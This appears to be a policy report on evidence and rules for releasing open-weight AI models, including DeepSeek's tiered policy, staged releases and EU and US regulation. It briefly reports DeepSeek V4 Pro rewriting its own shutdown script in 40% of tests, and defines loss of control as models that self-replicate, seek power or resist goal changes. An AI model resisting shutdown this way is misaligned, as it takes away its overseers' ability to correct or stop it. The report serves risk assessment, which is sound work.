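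Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may remember the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Anthropic tries to remove such material but says doing so "is not an exact science". On a danger test, contamination can exaggerate the risk from a single model, but it can also hide the risk a new model adds. If an older model has memorised the answers, the new one appears to add less than it does.

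Some benchmarks have become too easy. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks in a standard set of hacking challenges when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic says its existing cyber benchmarks can no longer track progress, so a later model could be far more dangerous and get almost the same score.

### What incidents can add

Incidents are the only evidence in which people with harmful aims attempt every step needed to cause harm. But most misuse of open-weight models may go unnoticed, in which case a lack of recorded incidents is very weak evidence that little harm is occurring. For catastrophic harms, clear evidence from incidents would also come only after a catastrophe had occurred.

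Past attacks can still help evaluators interpret other evidence. Gupta and colleagues compared their experts' estimates of success with how often known attempts at similar attacks succeeded. The estimates for the radiological plans were higher than the historical rates, both for delivering a weapon and for causing mass casualties. The comparison gives the estimates some basis outside the experts' opinions, but past attackers had different tools and may have differed in other ways from the people in the scenarios.

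The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently did not expect harm to rise in proportion to novices' success. This is one of the few published figures that link a test result to a change in risk, but it is a guess about an event with little historical data. Forecasters surveyed for the laboratory trial had expected models to raise completion from 12% to 27%, but the trial found no measurable increase.

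### Trials and release schedules

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The proposed solution is to run large trials about every six months and use cheaper benchmarks in between. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can strengthen its safeguards.

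The co-author says that this works only if release decisions can be meaningfully reversed, which rules out open weights. An open-weight developer could wait for a trial of its own model, but this would mean a long delay. It could also use a trial of a closed model with similar abilities, since the best open models arrive some months after the closed ones they match. That would be quicker, but the developer would have to show that the two models are similar and account for abilities people could add by modifying the weights.

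### What evaluators should disclose

Outsiders need detailed reporting to judge whether a negative result is meaningful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents developers publish with their models. It covers what danger a test is meant to detect, how the testers built and graded it, how they tried to get the model's best performance, what human results they compared the model's results with, and how they reached their conclusion. Reviewers give each requirement one point if it is satisfied, half a point if it is partially satisfied, and none if it is not satisfied.

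The standard's developers tried it on existing model reports, and Gupta and colleagues say that none met all the criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three leading developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate it, partly to find out which requirements are hard to meet. A high score would mean that a developer had described its tests well, but the tests could still be weak or the model dangerous.

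STREAM's first version concentrates on benchmarks, and guidance for trials followed in May 2026. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word assumes an improvement and does not specify how a study was designed or what it was meant to estimate. The trials described above measured the accuracy of answers, the quality of plans and the completion of laboratory work, and "uplift" could refer to any of these.

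Hong and colleagues set a good example of disclosure. They registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They reported the trial's low statistical power along with its result. They also reported lowering the pass mark for one task after the trial ended but before they learned the group assignments, so readers can judge how much that change matters.

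Publishing a detailed test of dangerous knowledge can itself be dangerous. Zhang notes that secrecy reduces this hazard but makes it harder for others to verify a result. Developers can keep the questions private and still publish the number of attempts, the tools, the comparison group and the uncertainty. For open weights, they also need to state which version they tested. If the released model refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did, its low score can badly understate what people could do with the model once they download it.

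## How have developers decided without a fixed threshold?

OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss on a danger threshold that outsiders could not see and on a comparison with models people could already download. DeepSeek's policy, announced on 3 December 2026, relies much more on comparison. It requires more evidence the higher a new model ranks against existing ones, so no fixed test score decides whether DeepSeek publishes the weights. Two other Chinese developers had released strong models in stages that summer. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to hosted users eleven days before publishing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave vetted partners access first.

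DeepSeek set out its policy in a 12-page summary. According to 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), the policy aims to manage the risks of open weights while keeping their value, without treating openness itself as a risk. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders check how a model behaves. Users can also keep data on their own machines and build defences that don't depend on a single provider, as Hugging Face did in July. These arguments support open release in general, but DeepSeek still needs a way to decide about each model.

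### Two approvals for one model

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Each now needs separate approval, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model for months while keeping its weights private.

The policy covers four areas of risk, which DeepSeek assesses separately:

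- **Cyberattacks**, especially large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning help with any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- **Harmful manipulation**, which includes persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

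In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to show why the second question matters, since a model that can deceive people but is not inclined to is a different case from one that does so readily.

For open weights, however, the answer to the second question may change, because fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it previously refused. The answer to the third cannot depend on a host's filters.

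DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release again with its server-side safeguards switched off. Press accounts of the policy do not mention whether DeepSeek fine-tunes the model before these tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If it does not, trained refusals could still hide dangerous abilities.

### How the tiers work

DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading controlled-access models. It uses the comparison to place the candidate in one of three tiers in each risk area.

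| Tier | Where the candidate stands | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, guardrail-free tests, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
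| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

As ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy, a model that reaches L3 in any one area faces the strictest requirement, whatever its overall ranking. A model could be mediocre at most tasks and still be the best open model at breaking into computer networks, which an average score would hide. A model rated L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks would therefore need a safety margin before DeepSeek could publish it.

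智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that, among the safeguards required at L2, DeepSeek will give priority to those that still work after release. For open weights, this favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding refusals later, at least in areas where filtering works. DeepSeek must "consider" staged release at L2 but doesn't have to use it.

Accounts of the policy differ on what DeepSeek ranks. 智东西 describes L1 as lower risk than the strongest open model, 刘 as less capable, and 观察者网 as scoring lower on the relevant benchmarks. The difference could change a model's tier. If two models were equally good at finding software flaws but one attacked real systems without being asked, that one would be riskier without being more capable.

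How DeepSeek runs the comparison matters as much as the wording. If it tests its own model carelessly and a rival's model thoroughly, its own will rank too low and need less evidence. OpenAI did the opposite with gpt-oss, giving its own model extra training and leaving the rivals as they were. DeepSeek could avoid this bias by trying at least as hard to get the best results from its own model as from the reference models.

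When a reference model is a competitor's closed model, DeepSeek can normally test it only with the host's safeguards on, which may lower its score. That would bring down the L3 line and make DeepSeek's rule stricter than it intended. This mistake is safer than DeepSeek underrating its own model, but it could keep useful models private unnecessarily.

### The red-line analysis and the written record

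A candidate that reaches L2 or L3 needs a red-line analysis, which compares its remaining risk with outcomes DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its five red lines, which span the four risk areas, from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to 观察者网, the analysis considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Tse and colleagues use the same three dimensions for open-weight releases, plus a fourth, societal resilience.

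The lack of a separate entry for society's defences could matter in cybersecurity, where the danger depends on how quickly companies install fixes. DeepSeek could count slow fixes as part of the deployment environment, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek weighs benefits to defenders against possible misuse. But a separate entry would make society's defences harder to overlook.

DeepSeek then combines its test results with a model of how each harm could happen. 智东西 lists five items that it records in each risk estimate:

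1. how severe the harm would be;
2. how likely it is;
3. how uncertain the estimate is, and why;
4. how much risk this release adds;
5. how much it contributes to risk that has built up over many releases.

This list is useful because it separates several questions that a single rating would combine. For example, if a model makes a severe attack slightly more likely, and several open models already make the same attack possible, the severity would be high and the added risk small, but the cumulative risk might be serious. Someone who disagreed with the decision could say which of these judgements was wrong.

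Outsiders will see only part of the reasoning. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose model it releases. The card will state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the reasons for the release. This could improve on the many open releases that came with no such explanation. Readers will be able to challenge the ranking if the summaries include the number of attempts, the tools used and the scores of the reference models. A summary that reported only "an acceptable margin" would give them almost nothing to check.

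DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. This rule applies at every tier, so a low tier does not guarantee release. But the tier determines how closely DeepSeek has to examine the model, and a danger is easier to miss when only the ordinary assessment is required.

### When a rival's release lowers the requirements

DeepSeek's tiers move whenever another developer publishes a stronger model. For example, until late July 2026, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model and reached step 11 on average in the 32-step simulated network attack. Moonshot then published Kimi K3, which reached step 17. If DeepSeek's policy had applied at the time and used only this test, a new DeepSeek model that averaged step 15 would have been L2 on 26 July and L1 two days later. DeepSeek would no longer have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although neither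 the model nor the possible harm had changed.

The same level of ability can drop from L3 to L1 within months. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If Opus 4.6 was among the leading closed models then, an open-weight candidate with its abilities would have been L3. By June, closed models had improved, so GLM-5.2 would probably have been L2. By August, Kimi K3 was available, so a new model at that level would have been L1.

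Some of this movement is reasonable. If people can already download a better model, withholding a worse one may prevent little harm, and a long investigation would take time that evaluators could spend on something more dangerous. DeepSeek's rule is also stricter in one respect than a pure test of marginal risk, because a candidate that only equals the strongest open model is still L2, even though it might add almost nothing to what people can do.

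The rule works less well when the stronger model is too expensive for a lone criminal to run, as Kimi K3 is. Suppose DeepSeek made a slightly weaker model that ran on one ordinary computer. It would be L1 because a stronger open model existed, but it could give that criminal an ability that Kimi K3 did not. This case is realistic because developers often publish a smaller version of a large model. If DeepSeek's own models can serve as references, publishing the large version would automatically make a weaker small one L1.

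DeepSeek could fix this by choosing a separate reference model for each threat actor. For a state agency, the reference could be the strongest model anyone can download. For someone with a laptop, it would be the strongest one that runs on a laptop. DeepSeek could make this correction in its record of the risk each release adds, but evaluators may already have concluded from the tier that they need not look closely.

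A careless developer can also lower the requirements for a careful one. If a company with no safety policy published a model as good as the best closed ones, DeepSeek could put anything weaker in L1. The record of cumulative risk should show this happening, but the published tiers don't set a level of cumulative risk at which even a relatively weak model would need more scrutiny.

The middle tier, L2, could also disappear. It covers the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones, which AISI put at four to seven months for cyber tasks in July 2026. If open models caught up completely, a candidate would be either weaker than both groups or level with both, so it would get either the ordinary assessment or the strictest one. The policy would then require the most from DeepSeek's staff when they had the fewest closed models to learn from.

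DeepSeek V4 Pro shows another limit of ranking. Concordia AI found that the model's capabilities were less dangerous than those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested, so it would probably have been L1 throughout. Yet the model rewrote its own shutdown script in 40% of relevant tests without guardrails. A model can rank low among existing models even if those models are unsafe, or if it has a worrying tendency that a comparison of abilities would miss.

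### Who decides whether the margin is large enough

At L3, the decision depends on the safety margin, which is the distance between the remaining risk and a red line. DeepSeek has given no number for a sufficient margin. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis. How to measure the margin is an unsolved problem for the industry, according to 智东西.

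Developers have no settled way to decide how far a model's remaining risk must be below a red line, partly because neither has a clear unit. A red line usually describes an outcome, such as a model giving someone decisive help with a biological weapon. The remaining risk is a judgement based on test scores, assumptions about attackers and guesses about how long safeguards will last. Two careful experts could agree on all the scores and still disagree about whether the risk was far enough below the red line. A developer keen to publish could also choose the more convenient answer without breaking any stated rule.

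DeepSeek could reduce that freedom by committing before testing, as Zhang proposes for threat actors. For example, it might promise to withhold the weights if a fine-tuned version completed a specified kind of network attack in more than one of twenty attempts.

DeepSeek's own staff make these judgements. The company's AI ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee oversees the policy, considers major revisions, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Any open release at L2 or above needs its approval. It can invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary.

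Legal and operations staff on the committee may notice problems that safety researchers miss, and because the committee includes managers, it has the authority to stop a release. ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test. But the results then go to the committee, which includes product staff and managers whose company may lose money or prestige if it withholds a model.

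Journalists raised this conflict as soon as the policy appeared. 刘 doubts whether companies in such a competitive industry will strictly keep their own promises, especially when safety conflicts with profit. 观察者网 asks how DeepSeek will rate its next important model and how much of the assessment it will publish. These are sensible questions about a new policy, but they do not show that DeepSeek will break it. How DeepSeek handles the first L2 or L3 model it wants to publish will be much better evidence.

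DeepSeek reduced the conflict when it commissioned the V4 Pro assessment by giving up any right to veto the findings. It could do the same with a red-line analysis by letting an outside group with access to the weights publish its own view of the margin. The group could leave out dangerous details and still state whether it agreed with the decision.

The policy's status is also uncertain. Only 观察者网, which worked from copies that readers had saved, seems to have reported its removal from DeepSeek's website. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews described the policy without mentioning a withdrawal. DeepSeek may have been correcting or reconsidering the document, or there may have been a technical fault. Until DeepSeek restores or replaces the document, it will be hard to hold the company to it.

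### What can happen after publication

智东西 reports that DeepSeek plans to publish a model card for released weights and, where appropriate, a technical report, to give users the information they need to use the weights safely. Its licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms. After release, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its models and provide a contact channel for reporting problems.

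These measures may help responsible users but can do little to stop anyone else. The licence is a particularly weak protection. DeepSeek publishes weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Any ban on harmful use would therefore have to come from separate terms, which a criminal running a private copy would have little reason to obey.

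DeepSeek can use reports of problems to improve its next round of tests and its hosted version, but not to fix the copies people have already downloaded.

观察者网 reports that two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. If this works, it protects people even after the weights are public. As with filtering training data, a company would have to show that the lost abilities were hard to restore through fine-tuning, and that defenders could still do their work.

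### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks as a safeguard. It also reported the model's results on cyber tests and gave vetted partners access. Under DeepSeek's later policy, GLM-5.3 would have been at least L2 for cyberattacks if it matched Kimi K3. DeepSeek now promises to consider staged releases like Z.ai's at that level.

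A delay like this can create a defender-first window, a period in which defenders can use a model and attackers cannot. According to Commey, this works only if defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute or the developer publishes the weights, whichever comes first.

Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, which Commey uses for illustration, and defenders take 60 days on average to find and repair the relevant flaws. If both happen at constant rates, the chances after different delays are as follows.

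| Delay before publication | Chance that a given adversary already has a substitute | Chance that a given defender is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4% | 21% |
| Three months | 21% | 78% |
| One year | 61% | Nearly 100% |

With a two-week delay, adversaries would rarely find a substitute in time, but almost four in five defenders would still be exposed when the weights came out. A year would be enough for nearly all defenders, but by then most sophisticated adversaries would have something equivalent. Under these assumptions, a delay of a few months would be much more useful than either. However, the 60-day figure is invented, and a few organisations that repair flaws within days might get most of what they need from two weeks.

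The choice of partners matters because a browser maker can use the model to find a flaw and send the fix to all its users, while a hospital can mostly protect only itself. If there is time for only a few partners, the makers of widely used software should usually come first, although this leaves out small organisations with unusual systems that nobody else will check.

A security fix protects people only once they install it, but attackers can use it to locate the flaw as soon as it is published. Epoch AI demonstrated this risk in October, when GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. If a partner publishes a fix on the last day of the window before release and the developer releases the weights the next morning, attackers will have both the fix and a model that can exploit the flaw. The window should therefore last until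 most users have installed the important fixes.

Epoch AI's test also came about two months after the release, and Concordia AI compared GLM 5.3 with V4 Pro a month later. These studies help people understand the model now, but they could not have influenced Z.ai's decision in August. A stronger case for a staged release would include an outside test completed during the delay, early enough to postpone publication if the result was bad.

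A developer would need other evidence to show that the delay itself had worked. It could report how many partners had access, how many serious flaws they found, and what share of affected systems had the fixes by publication day, without giving details of unrepaired flaws. Without such figures, a two-week delay doesn't show that defenders had enough time.

The approach suits cybersecurity better than biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw and reach its users within days, while new vaccines or wider screening of DNA orders take much longer. A two-week delay would do little to prepare a country for an outbreak. Early access might still help researchers test the model for biological risks, but the developer would need a different reason to believe that publication was safe.

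### What Kimi K3's eleven days achieved

Moonshot waited almost as long with Kimi K3, but it may not have done so for safety reasons. A company might host a model before releasing its weights to fix faults, earn money from early customers or finish preparing the files.

Whatever the reason for the delay, it let AISI and CAISI publish their assessment of the model's cyber abilities before the weights came out, which gave people responsible for computer networks some warning. Moonshot could also still have changed its plans if the results had been alarming.

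But the eleven days did not give defenders a head start on attackers, because both could use the hosted model from the first day. The hosted model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the AISI and CAISI tests. Attackers using the hosted service did risk having their accounts closed, though, and could not yet fine-tune a private copy. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai chose who got access first. The two delays differed by only three days, so the releases differed much more in who had early access than in how long they had it.

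Both delays were short compared with the time needed for a serious assessment. OpenAI allowed 14 business days just for changes suggested by METR's review of the gpt-oss study, and participants in the laboratory trial of novices worked for eight weeks. Two weeks may be enough to repeat automated cyber tests, but it is too short to find out how much a model helps people with a long and difficult plan.

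### Green, yellow and red

Three months after GLM-5.3, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a broader framework for release decisions. Tse and colleagues use their four dimensions to place a release in a green, yellow or red zone.

The colours come from the authors' earlier framework for advanced AI in general. When the Shanghai laboratory applied it in 2025, green meant that a developer could deploy a model normally and keep monitoring it, yellow called for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red meant suspending development, deployment or both. A yellow line was an early warning of danger, and a red line marked a level of risk the laboratory considered intolerable.

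These responses are harder to apply to open weights. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights but can then monitor their use only through public reports and research. In the yellow zone, controlled deployment would in practice mean hosted access, or early access for selected users. In the red zone, the developer would keep the weights private. The hardest decisions are therefore likely to be in the yellow zone, because a developer that hosts its model can add safeguards and continue deployment, but an open-weight developer has to decide when, if ever, the model has become green.

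Greater societal resilience could move a model from yellow to green. If a model is yellow because too many networks have an unrepaired flaw, it could become green once their owners install the fix, since publishing the same model would then do less harm. This fits the defender-first window well, because it gives a developer a reason to end the delay when defenders are ready rather than on a date chosen in advance.

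DeepSeek's tiers can fall for a different reason, since a rival's release can move a candidate from L2 to L1 even if no network has become safer. Tse and colleagues also take existing models into account, but they regard the added risk as minimal only when the same abilities are already cheap and easy to get. An open model that needs 64 specialised chips would meet DeepSeek's description of a reference model, but it would not be cheap or easy for most people to use. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework is better on this point, although it requires more judgement.

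Developers can still be unsure which zone a particular model belongs in. In its 2025 study, the Shanghai laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need more detailed threat modelling to say more. A host could treat those models as yellow and add filters. An open-weight developer that treated them as yellow would have to keep the weights private until it had better evidence or society had better defences.

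## What do laws and public bodies ask for?

So far, developers have mostly written their own rules for publishing weights and judged their own evidence. Most governments still let the developer choose the evidence and decide whether to release, though they could require particular evidence or make the decision themselves. The table compares five sets of rules and official advice.

| | Must the developer describe paths to harm? | What evidence must it produce? | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Who can stop a release? |
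|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as applied through its Code of Practice | Yes, for the most advanced models | Tests, risk estimates and a report to the regulator | The developer | The developer or the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Partly | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The developer | Only the developer |
| NIST's draft guidance (US) | Advised | Advised tests and records | The developer | Only the developer |
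| China's rules and guidance | Advised | Security assessments of some public AI services | The government, for those services | The government, for those services |
| UK AI Security Institute's advice | Not set out as a separate step | Advised audits and worst-case tests | The developer | Only the developer |

### What is in force in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the five that both legally requires developers to assess a model's dangers and lets a regulator order the model off the market. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a later law postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The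 delay does not affect the duties for models.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code for these models expect the threshold to become a poor guide. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the code for about 5 to 15 companies, but hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to focus on risks specific to the most capable models. This would keep the work manageable, but it could miss an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best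 closed ones. Such a model may add risk even if it has no new abilities.

The Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. *Navigating the AI Act*, by the accounting firm BDO, explains that developers of exempt models need not keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still respect copyright law and summarise the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so their developers must assess the danger even if they publish the weights.

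The licence must also be open. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence has no such limits. A small DeepSeek model could therefore qualify if it met the Act's other conditions, but a DeepSeek model with systemic risk would need the full assessment.

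### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act sets out these duties in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten detailed commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Signing does not prove compliance with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way.

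Signatories to the Code must always examine four dangers: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four. For each danger, signatories must write scenarios and work out how the model could lead to harm. The Code calls this risk modelling and notes that many people call it threat modelling. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks and consider examples that include child abuse material.

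The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so a company could describe its attackers almost as vaguely as many did in the policies that Zhang reviewed. The Code is far more precise about who might steal unreleased weights. These potential thieves include a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial attack infrastructure. But the duty to guard against theft ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it does not apply to a model weaker than one people can already download. An equally precise description of the people who might misuse published weights would be more useful for an open release.

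The testing requirements suit open weights better. Developers must be able to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it in each scenario, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one method. They must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. Safeguards must also be robust enough for the planned form of release, including against hostile fine-tuning. A developer that tested an open-weight model only behind its own filters would not meet these requirements.

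Most models also need tests by independent evaluators. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, about twice as long as Z.ai waited before publishing GLM-5.3. If a developer searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any, it may proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The results go into a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. These help the AI Office notice, for example, when a model scored badly because it refused to answer. Small companies may give less detail, although their models' weights spread as easily as those from large companies.

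The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If it believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days later, provided the developer first sends a shorter one justifying the release. Published weights can spread around the world in those three weeks, so the AI Office should insist on the full report before an open release.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

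Under the Code, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four named dangers, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The EU therefore requires capability thresholds but lets each developer choose its own. Two developers could test equally capable models in the same way and reach opposite decisions while both comply with the Code.

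CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because companies must set the tiers in advance, they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. This restrains them, but they can still revise the safety framework that contains the tiers. They must record how and why they changed it and give the AI Office the new version, so the regulator would at least see a revision made for convenience.

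The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. All three are bigger problems for open-weight models, which usually need a wider margin. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, so a developer faces much the same uncertainty as DeepSeek does at L3.

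If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed. It must then withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. For open weights, only the steps taken before publication are likely to achieve much. The report to the AI Office must explain why the risk is acceptable and what could make that explanation invalid. For an open-weight model, the explanation might become invalid if someone finds a way to restore, with few resources, knowledge that was removed from the training data.

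### Comparing a model with one already judged safe

The Code also provides a shortcut based on comparison. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular danger if it meets three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
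- It knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The developer of a qualifying model can skip the independent tests for that danger. If the model qualifies for every danger, the developer also faces fewer requests for updated reports.

DeepSeek uses the strongest available models as references, whether or not they are safe. The Code generally requires a reference model to have passed a full assessment and to have had acceptable risks. This makes it harder for a careless competitor to lower the standard. The main exception is for models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. These can serve as references without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

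The developer must also have access to the reference model's weights and know enough about the model to assess it fully. The Code assumes that a company meets this condition for its own models. A rival's open-weight model might qualify, but only if the rival has also disclosed enough about how it built the model.

The shortcut could go wrong when a company uses its own hosted model as the reference for an open release. Suppose the hosted model is acceptable because filters block dangerous requests, and the new model has the same benchmark scores. Publishing the new model's weights would let people run it without those filters. The first and third conditions should rule this out, but a reviewer who looked only at the scores would miss the problem.

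If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment, but either step would come too late to affect an open release.

### How far the EU can enforce its rules

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections, impose fines and order a company to take a model off the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million.

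The Commission may struggle to use these powers quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and warned that nobody there was responsible for tracking the latest developments in AI. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post.

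The first test of these powers concerned safety incidents at AI laboratories, Euronews reported in October (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies mainly sell access to hosted models, so the case may reveal little about how the Commission would handle a disputed open release.

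In *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, Chang (2026) reports that the EU is testing Chinese open-weight models to learn what they can and cannot do, and is planning faster, automated responses to cyberattacks.

### The United States: monitoring, guidance and disclosure

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the White House on open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about risks, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to some weights.

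This approach gave the government much of the work of determining whether open models were dangerous. NTIA also wanted it to track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, because officials could study a danger in closed models before open ones caught up. The tests that CAISI and the UK institute ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026 resemble this monitoring. But monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results in time.

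The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, focused on what developers should do. The second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), comes closer than any of the other four to a complete threat-model approach.

Under the draft, a developer should predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, by looking at similar models already in use. The developer should then write "threat profiles" that name the actor, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself. For each profile, it should estimate the likelihood and impact of misuse compared with what existing models and other tools already allow. The estimate should also consider how many people might attempt the harm, what else they would need, and how well society could defend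 itself. The draft covers weapons, cyberattacks, child abuse material, and sexual images made without consent.

Several of its recommendations would make negative test results more convincing. Testers should try fine-tuning and consider each level of access an attacker could have, up to direct access to the weights. If they use a safer substitute for a dangerous task, the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, because otherwise a model might fail the test and still be able to cause the harm. If the testers have less time or expertise than the attackers, they should get extra help or an easier task.

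NIST also suggests comparing past risk predictions with what happened after similar models were released. A developer that predicted little misuse before three releases and then saw a lot would have good reason to distrust its fourth prediction. Even the partial record available for open-weight models would be more informative than unchecked predictions.

NIST suggests that developers offer hosted access before publishing weights, start with a small group of users, and leave a larger margin when risks are severe or uncertain. The developer judges the remaining risk against its own tolerance. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response to NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued that developers should not decide by comparing risk estimates with a fixed limit. They also wanted the guidance to allow capability thresholds and to treat developers of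 open models separately.

The future of NIST's draft guidance is unclear. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind both the guidance and the NTIA report. NIST invited comments on the draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, until 15 March 2025 and does not seem to have published a final version since. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still calls the guidance a draft and describes it as active as of August 2025.

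California has gone further by making disclosure compulsory. Its law SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards and use outside evaluators. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before deploying a new model. Deployment includes giving other people a model to copy or modify, so this requirement also applies to open-weight releases.

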